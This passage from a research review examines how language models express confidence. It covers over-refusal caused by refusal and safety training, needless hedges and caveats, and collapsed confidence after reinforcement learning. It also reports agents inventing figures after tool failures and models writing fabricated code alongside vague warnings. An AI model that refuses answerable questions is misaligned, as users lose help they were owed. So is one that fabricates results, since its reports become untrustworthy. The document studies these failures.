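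Models differed widely in how well their confidence tracked difficulty. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly moved, so each extra point of difficulty added almost a full point of overconfidence. On average, overconfidence rose by 0.73 points per point of difficulty for the six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models. Some reasoning models may have remembered the life tables. An automated judge found strong evidence of this in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it found strong evidence in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 responses, and that model was also well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.04.

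Michael and colleagues attribute the pattern to regression to the mean, which psychologists also use to explain it in people. Confidence is a noisy signal that changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) also supports the idea that models are poor judges of what they find easy. Models taking a graduate economics exam could identify the very hardest tasks, but otherwise their difficulty ratings barely tracked their success.

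Some underconfidence on easy questions is almost unavoidable. If a model gets 98% of a test right, its average confidence can be at most 2 points too high, but it can be far too low. This may explain small gaps, but it hardly explains o3's 22-point gap on the SAT.

These results don't show how many of the doubts were needless, because the researchers put each question to a model only once. For the three models that gave usable token probabilities, those probabilities tended to be higher than the stated confidence, which might mean that the models understated how sure they were. But the models reasoned before answering, and reasoning can inflate token probabilities. The results also don't cover worded hedges, because the researchers left out 54 responses that said things like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", which their plan had no rule for scoring.

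### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Refusal training is the best tested of several proposed causes of unwarranted hedging, because experimenters have changed what a model trains on and counted the correct answers it stopped giving. But most of these experiments measure complete refusals, and a model that refuses too often may not also hedge too often.

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes a common method, R-tuning. Developers find the questions a model gets wrong, then fine-tune it to answer those questions with "I don't know" and the others with their correct answers.

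A model trained to decline questions it can't answer often learns to decline questions it could have answered. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that this training cut accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 45.1% to 28.6%. The table shows the results of their own comparison for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, where CRaFT is their improved version of the method.

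| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% |
| Original model, told to say "I don't know" if it doesn't know | 53.9% | 20.8% | 25.3% |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers only | 55.0% | 38.1% | 6.9% |
| Refusal training | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% |
| CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% |

Refusal training reduced wrong answers by 20.0 points and right answers by 21.4 points. Refusals don't explain all of the lost right answers, because fine-tuning on correct answers alone also reduced them by 11.8 points, with few refusals. The fine-tuning itself seems to have damaged the model's recall. Compared with that fine-tuned version, the refusal-trained model gave 9.6 points fewer right answers and 24.9 points fewer wrong ones, a much better ratio. Some of the lost right answers may also have been lucky, since the researchers tested each question only once.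 A model that gets a question right half the time has good reason to decline it.

Zhu and colleagues propose two reasons why the refusals spread:

- **Similar questions get opposite labels.** Two questions can have nearly identical hidden states although the model gets one right and the other wrong. Training then pushes it to answer one and decline the other, and it may learn to decline both.
- **The labels go out of date.** The researchers fine-tuned the model on questions it already answered well, then retested it on multiple-choice questions where it had given the right answer a probability below 0.5. That probability rose on 69% of them. Under refusal training, the model would still be learning to say "I don't know" to these questions.

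CRaFT tries to fix both problems. It discards questions on which the model is improving, and picks the "I don't know" examples from those where the model's answers are least certain. The paper presents it as a remedy for excessive refusal, yet CRaFT gave fewer right answers than ordinary refusal training in seven of eight comparisons. It did better on the paper's own score, which works out as

score = right − wrong × (original right / original wrong)

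A model that declines questions at random scores zero, so the score measures how well a model declines the questions it would get wrong. On multiple-choice questions, CRaFT raised Llama 3's score from 20.4 to 34.0 by cutting wrong answers from 21.6% to 9.6%. The model also declined many more questions overall, and right answers fell from 63.9% to 53.3%.

The excessive refusals may have a simpler cause. In all the refusal training, four out of five examples had the answer "I don't know", which could by itself teach a model to decline too often.

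A model trained to decline unanswerable questions may not do so when the prompt doesn't tell it to. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model stopped declining, and its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

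### Prompts that ask for caution

That paper recommends putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. But even with no change in training, such an instruction can make a model decline questions it would have answered correctly. In Zhu and colleagues' test, telling the original Llama 3 to say "I don't know" when it didn't know cut wrong answers by 12.4 points and right answers by 12.9.

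*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses a two-pass procedure that can directly reveal correct answers lost to refusal. The model may decline questions on the first pass, then must answer those questions on the second. If it gets many of them right, it was declining too much. The researchers control how readily models decline by changing how strongly the prompt encourages refusal and how many of its examples are refusals.

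Prompts have been shown to make models refuse too often. They probably also cause needless hedges, since models hedge more when a prompt asks them to, but showing this would require checking the hedged answers for consistency.

### Safety training and stock caveats

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but it can also make the model refuse harmless ones. *OR-Bench* (2024) defines over-refusal as declining when a safe and plausible answer is possible, and gives the example "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" A model that declines this question has misjudged the risk, which is a different error from misjudging its own knowledge.

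Training a model to refuse harmful requests can interact with training it to refuse questions it can't answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) tested both orders. Models that had safety training first refused harmful requests but gave substantially fewer correct answers to factual questions. When safety training came last, the models kept their factual accuracy and learned both kinds of refusal. The researchers suggest that safety training followed by knowledge-refusal training can suppress answers in general. The experiment did not measure caveats.

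The idea that safety training adds stock caveats to answers remains a conjecture. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) offer one version of it in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of how it wants its models to behave. They worry that training Claude to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even where this doesn't serve the user, could teach it to care more about covering itself than about helping. They say that narrow training often has broad effects of this kind, but the document doesn't include an experiment.

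Outsiders can't easily test the idea on commercial models. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) notes that even for open-weight models, developers don't disclose the data behind the tuned versions, which makes it hard to find the causes of the models' refusals. Its main experiments therefore start from base models, so that the researchers control the training that follows.

### Copying cautious examples

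A model may also hedge because it learned from text that hedges. Some indirect evidence supports this. In Gani and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning made models sound much less decisive without a matching drop in internal confidence. Chen and colleagues trained a Classical Chinese model that copied the polite professions of ignorance in its sources.

Neither study shows that imitation causes needless hedges in an assistant's answers. Gani and colleagues measured hedges in reasoning traces, and the Chinese model had no post-training. To test this directly, researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same correct answers, hedged for one copy and unhedged for the other. They could then compare how often each copy hedges on new questions that it reliably gets right.

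### What developers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models to avoid needless hedging. In the October 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

OpenAI gives no numbers, but suppose these outcomes are worth 1, 0.7, 0, −1 and −2 points. If the chance of being right is *p*, a plain answer earns 3*p* − 2 points on average and a hedged one earns 1.7*p* − 1. Hedging is the best choice when *p* is between about 59% and 77%. Other values that fit the ranking would move these limits, but a plain answer would still be best once *p* is close enough to 1.

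OpenAI illustrates this with MD5 hashes, strings of 32 characters that a program computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model can memorise it. OpenAI counts giving it plainly as correct and adding "If I remember correctly" as a minor issue. The model would not have memorised the hash of "gremlin", so it should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool.

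OpenAI's general rule is to express uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior". Unlike the consistency test, this rule accounts for the stakes. A small doubt about a drug dose may be worth mentioning when the same doubt about a film's release date isn't. A later update to the *Model Spec*, in August 2026, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

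Anthropic's constitution criticises help given in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way" and lists unnecessary caveats as a sign of too much caution. It also says Claude should avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has", which is close to the definition of faithful calibration. Askell and colleagues call deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and treat it as a breach of honesty.

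This guidance describes what the companies want, and their models may behave differently. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the opening of the *Model Spec* describes what the company is "trying to optimize for". Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to its constitution.

### Do models hedge too little?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that models are generally overconfident, and the models that Michael and colleagues tested had an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. Worrying about needless hedges may therefore seem odd.

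But a low overall rate of hedging doesn't show which answers are hedged. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, gets 80 right and hedges ten answers, eight of which are right. It hedges too little, because 18 of its 20 wrong answers have no hedge. If it reliably answers those eight questions correctly, most of its hedges are also needless. Among ordinary answers, Sadi and colleagues found that some right ones contained hedges and most wrong ones did not.

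The average also depends on the choice of questions. In Michael and colleagues' study, about two-thirds of the questions came from the true-or-false trivia and a test of spotting false answers, and the models were overconfident on both. With enough SAT questions, the same models would have looked underconfident on average.

The objection is more convincing as an argument about priorities, because a false claim stated as fact will often do more harm than a true one with a needless "I think". But needless hedges also do harm. The puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues suggests that people reject correct suggestions more often when the suggestions are hedged.

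## Collapsed uncertainty

Uncertainty can collapse in either an assistant's stated confidence or its answers without collapsing in the other. A model might give five different answers to a hard problem and state 95% confidence in each. Another might give the same answer every time, even though other answers are also defensible.

The two kinds of collapse need different measurements. For stated confidence, researchers can calculate an effective number of values,

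exp(−Σ *p* log *p*)

where *p* is the share of responses that state a given value and the sum runs over all the values. A model that uses two values equally often scores 2, and one that gives the same value 98% of the time and a second value otherwise scores about 1.1. For answers, researchers measure how much repeated replies differ in meaning.

### A few high numbers

Wang and colleagues studied what they call the confidence prior, the distribution of confidence values that a reasoning model states at the start of reinforcement learning. They sampled ten responses to each of about 37,000 mathematics questions from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and Olmo 3 7B. In all three models, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and most stated one of a few high values. This pattern also held among wrong answers.

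They then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that penalises the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. This lowered the ECE during training but did not raise the AUROC. The trained model scored 39.1 percentage points lower on MinervaMath, a hard mathematics test, than on the easier MATH-500 (about 52% against 91%), but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model moved its confidence among a few favoured values without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the test results don't fully support this. Average AUROC on eight mathematics tests rose from 0.719 before training to 0.824 after it, although on MinervaMath it rose only from 0.608 to 0.616. The choice of questions could explain part of the discrepancy. Training used only questions on which the model's attempts included both right and wrong answers, so it left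 out the easy and hopeless questions that are simplest to tell apart.

### Why rare values stay rare

The explanation that Wang and colleagues propose is that a model learns little about confidence values it rarely states. Suppose it chooses among values *c*₁ to *c_K* and states *c_i* with probability

π_*i* = exp(η_*i*) / Σ exp(η_*j*)

Training adjusts the scores η. Let *u_i* be the average reward for stating *c_i*, so that the average reward overall is *J* = Σ π_*j* *u_j*. A small increase in η_*i* raises π_*i* at a rate of π_*i*(1 − π_*i*) and lowers every other π_*j* at a rate of π_*i*π_*j*. The effect on the average reward is therefore

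∂*J*/∂η_*i* = π_*i* *u_i* − π_*i* Σ π_*j* *u_j* = π_*i*(*u_i* − *J*)

The term in brackets is the advantage, which is how much better this value does than the model's average. The gradient is the advantage multiplied by the probability of stating the value, so training barely reinforces a value that the model almost never states, however good it would be.

Suppose a model states 0.95 with probability 0.98 and 0.5 with probability 0.02, on questions where it has a 50% chance of being right. Stating 0.95 gives an average squared error of 0.25 + 0.45², or 0.4525, and stating 0.5 gives 0.25. The reward is the negative of the squared error, so the model's average reward is about −0.448. Stating 0.5 has a large advantage, about 0.198, but the gradient is only 0.02 × 0.198, or about 0.004. If the model stated both values equally often, the gradient would be about 0.051, nearly 13 times as large.

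Sampling makes this worse. Wang and colleagues trained on groups of eight responses per question. In the example, the chance that all eight responses give a confidence of 0.95 is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. Such a group provides no information about whether a lower confidence would have received a higher reward.

The formula limits how fast the model can change, but not where it ends up. Stating 0.5 is still the best policy in the example, and each small gain in its probability makes the next gain larger. With enough training, the model should learn to state 0.5, unless it never does so during training. The argument therefore applies to training runs of realistic length (160 steps in these experiments).

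### CalibSFT

The remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning that spreads out the model's confidence before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and calculate the share that are right, *q*. Each response then gets a confidence target

*c** = 0.5*q* + 0.5*z*

where *z* is 1 if that response is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, its right responses get a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3. The average target is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which matches the success rate. A model that can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones therefore does best by stating 0.6, while one that can has a reason to separate them.

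The model always answers many questions correctly and always answers many others incorrectly, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. The researchers therefore drew the same number of examples for each of 100 target values. They trained the model on the confidence statement in every example, but on the reasoning and answer only when the answer was right, to keep it from learning to imitate its own mistakes.

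The table shows averages over eight mathematics tests and eight other tests, such as trivia and reading. The calibration reward is the one described above.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Right-or-wrong reward only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
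| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Calibration reward | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then calibration reward | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT also improved the average ECE and AUROC of four other reinforcement learning methods. With the calibration reward, it raised the effective number of confidence values on the mathematics tests from 7 to 49. Average confidence also followed difficulty better, as its correlation with accuracy across the eight tests rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

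A wider spread of confidence values does not by itself make them more accurate, however, because a model can still assign them to the wrong answers. Without the step that balances the targets, the fine-tuned model's effective number of values was only 3.3, against 29.9 with balancing, but its AUROC was slightly higher (0.817 against 0.799) and its Brier score slightly better (0.166 against 0.173). This comparison was made before reinforcement learning, the stage in which the spread is supposed to help. On the other tests, CalibSFT alone lowered the AUROC while nearly halving the ECE.

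### Stuck in the middle

Models can also give middling confidence scores to most items. *SenseAI* (Kabalisa, 2026) describes a dataset of 1,439 financial news items that GPT-5 models, mostly GPT-5.2, labelled from "bearish" to "bullish", with a percentage confidence for each label. About 71% of the scores fell between 60% and 69%, and none exceeded 84%. A human reviewer corrected labels given 70% confidence about as often as those given 60%.

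Kabalisa calls this over-hedging, but whether the model was too cautious depends on which labels count as correct. The reviewer accepted only about 49% of the labels unchanged, so an average confidence of 65.6% looks too high. But nearly all the corrections were one-step changes, such as from "slightly bullish" to "bullish". If those near misses count as correct, the confidence was far too low. The dataset is small and had only one reviewer, but it is a useful example of confidence scores that cluster without being extreme.

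### Confidence that ignores lost information

If confidence tracks the evidence, it should fall when part of that evidence is removed. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Confidence Fails* with 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which then became the right choice. The last column shows the percentage of all questions that a model answered wrongly with a stated confidence above 0.8.

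| Model | Confidence, all options | Confidence, right option removed | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.86 | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 | 0.87 | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.91 | 0.97 | 15.6% | 82.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 23.8% | 76.0% |

Confidence barely changed in the two GPT-4o models and rose in the two open-weight ones. GPT-5's confidence did fall, by 12 points, but its accuracy fell by 64. GPT-5 chose a wrong option more often than GPT-4o did, but under a quarter of its wrong choices came with high confidence, compared with more than two-thirds of GPT-4o's. The averages seem to include confidence in the "insufficient information" option, where high confidence would be appropriate, so the last column is better evidence than the averages.

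The wording of that option may have misled the models. The questions still contained all their clinical details, and only the right answer was missing from the choices. A model that could work out the answer could reasonably have rejected the claim that there was too little information to determine it.

In another part of the study, the researchers left the questions intact and added warnings that some details might be missing. Even the strongest warning lowered average confidence by only one to four points. The researchers treat this small drop as a failure, but the warnings were false and accuracy hardly changed, so there was little reason for confidence to fall.

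More recent models do better when the option is worded accurately. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with the option "None of the other answers is correct". They still picked a wrong option on 25% to 41% of 200 questions from the same Indian dataset, and on 6% to 18% of 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The prompt also told the models that such an option might be correct, so the improvement isn't necessarily due to the models. Afrasyab did not ask the models to state their confidence.

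Afrasyab also deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 conversations about health. As judged by language models from other companies, Claude Opus 4.8 answered as though nothing were missing in 8% of cases, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33%. The true rates may be higher, because on a sample of 50 replies, the four model judges approved 66% to 84% as suitably cautious, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. However, many of the shortened messages still contained enough to answer, and a confident reply to those isn't a fault.

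### Preference collapse

Preference training can make a model's answers less varied. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers, one preferred by 51% of raters and the other by 49%. An accurate reward model scores the first answer slightly higher. If training only maximises the reward, the model will give that answer every time, and its output will no longer reflect the preference of nearly half the raters.

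The KL penalty prevents this but introduces another distortion. When its weight β is 1, the best policy for two answers is

*p*_after(*y*) = *p*_before(*y*) × *p*_raters(*y*) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the two probabilities sum to one. The result matches the raters only if the model had no preference to begin with. Suppose the earlier model gave answer A a probability of 0.99, and 70% of raters prefer B. After training, A still has a probability of 0.297/(0.297 + 0.007), or about 0.98. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this preference collapse. In this example it wipes out the view of the majority.

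Training raises the raters' shares to the power 1/β, so a smaller β makes the model follow the raters more but exaggerates their preferences. If β is 0.1 and the model starts out neutral, a 51:49 split becomes about 60:40, and a 70:30 split becomes more than 99.9 to 0.1. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that a lower β reduces diversity. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that, when groups disagree, the majority's preferred output becomes far more likely than the majority's share would justify. Better reward models wouldn't solve this, because the distortion arises even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly.

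The experiments by Xiao and colleagues are less convincing than the mathematics. They used Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B, which are now old, and compared the probabilities of two whole responses to the same prompt. The earlier model usually gave one of the two nearly all the probability. But longer responses generally have lower probabilities, as the researchers acknowledge, so the model would also appear to have a lopsided preference between two responses that express the same opinion at different lengths.

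Raters can add to the narrowing by preferring familiar text, which is called typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters favour responses to which base models assign higher probability, even among equally correct ones. Suppose the reward includes a bonus of α log *p*(*y*), where *p*(*y*) is the earlier model's probability. The best policy then raises that probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, three equally good answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 end up at about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

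### How right-or-wrong rewards narrow the answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can also favour one right answer over another. The gradient formula for confidence values also applies to whole answers. Suppose a model gives one right answer with probability 0.7, another right answer with probability 0.2 and a wrong one with probability 0.1. The average reward is 0.9. The gradients are 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for the common right answer, 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for the rarer one and −0.09 for the wrong one. Both right answers gain, but the common one gains faster, although both earn the same reward. Once the wrong answer has gone, the reward does not restore the original balance between the two right ones.

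Researchers call the general loss of variety during this training entropy collapse. Its extent depends heavily on the earlier stages. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3 7B through training. They sampled 16 answers per question on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

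| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons first) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the Think version's loss of diversity came from supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by two other models. The Instruct version was fine-tuned further on text from a wider range of sources and recovered some diversity, which DPO then removed. Reinforcement learning had little effect on average, but on grade-school mathematics it reduced the Instruct version's diversity by 37% of the base model's level. RL-Zero kept nearly all its diversity but got only 50% to 61% of those mathematics problems right, while Think got 93% right.

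In creative writing, the Think version's vocabulary became more varied while its stories became more alike in meaning. A user who sees different wording each time may not notice that the content varies less.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think version answer without reasoning, and its answers did not regain their variety. They conclude that nothing done at the time of use can fix the problem by itself, which goes further than this test supports. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method that prompts the model for several answers with a probability for each, then picks among them at random. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) cites a result in which this method recovered about two-thirds of a base model's diversity. The post-trained model can evidently still give some of the missing answers if the prompt asks for them.

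In Liu's tests, the severity varied by model. On TruthfulQA, the tuned version of Qwen3-14B gave ten answers with the same meaning on 28.5% of questions, compared with 1.0% for its base version. The figure was 5.5% for a tuned Llama model and 1.0% for a tuned Mistral. The measured rate also depends on how one judges whether two answers mean the same thing. In Liu's main test, the answers to 40% of questions counted as having a single meaning when compared by shared words, and 79% did when compared by sentence embeddings. Fine-tuning does not always narrow the range of answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes models whose answers were more varied than the target text.

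### When narrowing is harmless

Narrowing does no harm when it removes wrong answers to a question that has one right answer. To estimate how much of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among right answers only. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. In mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, as did 83% in a test of following instructions, where many different responses can be correct.

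Variety among right answers is useful even in mathematics, because a majority vote works better when the attempts are less alike. Two versions of Olmo 3 each got about 49% of a set of algebra problems right. A vote among 16 attempts raised accuracy by 15 points for the version with twice as much variety among its right answers, and by 7 points for the other. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered the accuracy of every version, because the models tended to converge on the misconception each question was designed to test.

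The danger is greater on questions with more than one defensible answer. Geographers disagree about whether the Nile or the Amazon is the longest river, partly because the starting point of each is disputed. Suppose a base model answers "the Nile" in 14 of 20 attempts and "the Amazon" in 6, and after post-training it gives "the Nile" in all 20. Agreement among its answers has risen from 0.7 to 1. Anyone who uses agreement to estimate internal confidence will conclude that the model is certain, and a plain "the Nile" will get a perfect score for faithfulness. Geographers still disagree, but neither the model's wording nor its repeated answers now shows this.

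Other signals may still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones when agreement cannot. In Liu's tests, agreement was identical for every question on which all ten answers agreed, so it could not separate right answers from wrong ones. The average token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603 on those questions, slightly better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

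## Whether several failures can occur in one response

A single response can be overconfident, hedge without cause and show collapsed uncertainty, but not about the same claim in the same channel. Suppose a response gives confidence *p* to a claim that has a chance *q* of being right. The response is overconfident about the claim if *p* is above *q* and underconfident if *p* is below *q*, so it can't be both.

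A stated confidence cannot be both too high and too low if it is judged by one standard and for one claim. It can be both if the standard changes. Suppose a model gives the same answer in 95% of its attempts, but answers that consistent are right 40% of the time. A stated confidence of 0.7 is then too low relative to the model's internal confidence and too high relative to its accuracy on such answers. It can also be both if the claim changes. A model that gives 0.6 to "Canberra is the capital of Australia" implicitly gives 0.4 to the denial, so if it is underconfident in the claim, it is overconfident in the denial.

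A response with several claims can contain both errors. Suppose a model writes a short biography that makes five claims. The model always gets the first three right and the last two wrong when asked about each one separately. In the biography, it hedges the three true claims, so readers give them a confidence of 0.5, and words the two false ones more firmly, so readers give them 0.75. The average confidence is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.75)/5 = 0.6, which equals the accuracy of the whole response, since three of the five claims are right. Yet the confidence in each claim is off by at least 0.5. The Brier score is 0.375, worse than the 0.24 that a confidence of 0.6 in every claim would give.

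Two expressions of confidence in the same claim can also err in opposite directions. Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of being right, and a model states it with "probably" and adds "Confidence: 95%". The number is too high, but if readers take "probably" to mean about 65%, the word is too weak.

### How collapse produces the other two failures

Collapsed uncertainty alone can produce both overconfidence and underconfidence. Suppose a model gives every claim a confidence of 0.8 and is right about 95% of easy claims and 40% of hard ones. It is underconfident by 0.15 on the easy claims and overconfident by 0.4 on the hard ones.

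A model that always states the same confidence can be overconfident on some claims and hedge needlessly on others only if that confidence lies between its accuracy on its hardest claims and its accuracy on its easiest. In this example, a model that always states 0.98 would be overconfident on both kinds of claim. The size of the error matters too, because 0.8 is hardly a needless hedge on a claim that is right 95% of the time, whereas 0.6 would be.

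Partial collapse has a similar effect. Suppose confidence follows accuracy too weakly, according to

*p* = 0.5 + 0.4*q*

The easy claims then get 0.88 and the hard ones 0.66. Confidence is too low when accuracy is above 0.5/0.6, or about 83%, and too high when it is below. Michael and colleagues found this pattern across whole question sets, with overconfidence on hard sets and underconfidence on easy ones.

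A general disclaimer can have the same effect as collapse. If a response opens with "Some of these details may be wrong" and then states everything plainly, the warning applies equally to every claim. It might lower readers' confidence in each claim from 1 to 0.8, which makes the false claims less misleading and the true ones less useful, but doesn't help readers tell them apart.

A response can contain both errors without being equally confident in every claim. The biography contains both, but its confidence varies between claims and is higher where it should be lower. This is a different fault from uniform confidence.

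### Claims inside long answers

Studies that score each claim in a long answer come closest to directly testing whether several failures can occur in one response. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested seven models on biographies and other long answers. The researchers had GPT-4o split each answer into single factual claims and check them against Wikipedia and Google Search. Models that looked well calibrated over whole responses did worse on individual claims. For Llama 3 8B's biographies, confidence based on agreement among repeated answers had an expected calibration error of 0.056 per response and 0.100 per claim, and a Brier score of 0.033 per response and 0.178 per claim.

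Part of that difference is arithmetic. If a response's confidence is the average over its claims, errors in opposite directions cancel, and the squared error of an average can't exceed the average squared error. Even perfectly calibrated claims would show the effect. Ten claims at 0.6 confidence, six of them right, have a Brier score of 0.24 when scored separately and 0 when scored as one response. The difference is a good reason to score claims individually, but it doesn't show that overconfident and underconfident claims appeared in the same response. The study also measured estimates of the model's confidence, not the wording a reader would see.

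Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had a newer model, DeepSeek Flash, state its confidence in each claim as it wrote. The model made five claims about each of 20 people. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the claims with Wikipedia articles without seeing the stated confidence. After a manual check, 83 claims were supported, five were contradicted and 12 could not be settled from the articles.

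Average confidence was 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the contradicted ones. Across all 88 settled claims, average confidence was 0.91 and accuracy was 94%, so the model was slightly underconfident overall, even though it gave high confidence to most of its false claims. Its confidence ranked supported claims above contradicted ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but that figure is based on only five false claims. Those five appeared in at most five of the 20 responses, and the paper doesn't report what else those responses contained. The researchers manually checked only the claims that Sonnet had marked as contradicted, and changed 15 of those 20 labels, so they would have missed any false claims that it had marked as supported.

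*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured needless hedges in long text. Twelve models revised 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT, with instructions to make them hold up under peer review. The study counted qualifications that had no support in the paragraph the model received. In paragraphs that analysed results, GPT-6-astra added 1.30 such qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. It also retracted 7.9% of the original claims, which the other models almost never did.

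Two PhD students then checked GPT-6-astra's changes against the full papers. The retractions mostly corrected claims that the authors had overstated, but most of the added qualifications were of no use to a careful reader. The same model therefore made both justified retractions and needless qualifications while doing the same task. The number of qualifications it added depended heavily on the prompt. When asked only to polish the text, GPT-6-astra added no more qualifications than the authors had. When asked for scientific accuracy, with no mention of review, it added about 80% as many as it did for peer review.

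Some of the added doubt was reasonable, because the model saw one paragraph and not the evidence behind it. But in a typical addition, the model wrote that the results "do not by themselves establish" a conclusion, which weakens the original claim but also makes a new claim about evidence the model had not seen. A sentence can therefore sound cautious about one claim and be overconfident about another.

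### Warnings followed by false details

Models sometimes warn that a programming request may be impossible to satisfy and then write the code anyway. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open-weight models 270 impossible requests. Some named a software package that doesn't exist, and others asked for an algorithm that contradicts a theorem. The models wrote ungrounded code in 54% of their responses. Of those responses, 66% gave no caveat, and another 19% said that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible before giving the code.

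These figures imply that about one response in ten to an impossible request combined a warning with invented code. The share of ungrounded answers with such a warning was 29% for the three models that invented least and 4% for the two oldest. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models first learn to notice a suspect request and only later learn to refuse it. This is plausible, but the comparison is between different models rather than stages of one model's training. The labels are also approximate, since the automated judge and the human labels agreed on the type of behaviour in only 67% of the cases checked.

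The warning was justified, but the model wrote the code as if the warning were false, so this isn't a combination of overconfidence and needless hedging. The study also gave the models 91 solvable tasks and found only one wrongful refusal in 1,547 responses, but it had no label for a correct solution with a needless warning.

A single label for a whole response can hide a conflict within it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) classifies the responses of AI agents whose tools returned no usable value. A response that gives a value without a warning counts as a fabrication. One that gives a value but warns that it may be unreliable counts as hedged. Hedged responses aren't included in the study's main measure, the dishonest rate. This distinction is sensible when the agent passes on a garbled account balance with a caution. It is less sensible when the agent invents a precise balance and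 adds a vague warning, because the reader still receives a false figure.

### Words and numbers that disagree

Post-training can affect different measures of a model's confidence differently. In tests by Terranova and colleagues, tuning generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities and agreement but improved that of hedges and stated percentages. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who scored the wrong options too, found instead that tuning worsened the calibration of stated percentages.

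Some of the hedges and numbers were also incoherent. Terranova and colleagues found models expressing less than 25% confidence in the option they had chosen out of four. Because one of the four must be right, the most likely option deserves at least 25%, and a model that chose it should never express less. Asking for a hedge also worsened the calibration of the probability of the answer's letter. Its average ECE was 0.11 when the model gave only the letter and 0.28 when the model also had to word its confidence after seeing five examples. But the study reports only the average performance of each channel, not how often a single response combined a firm number with a weak phrase.

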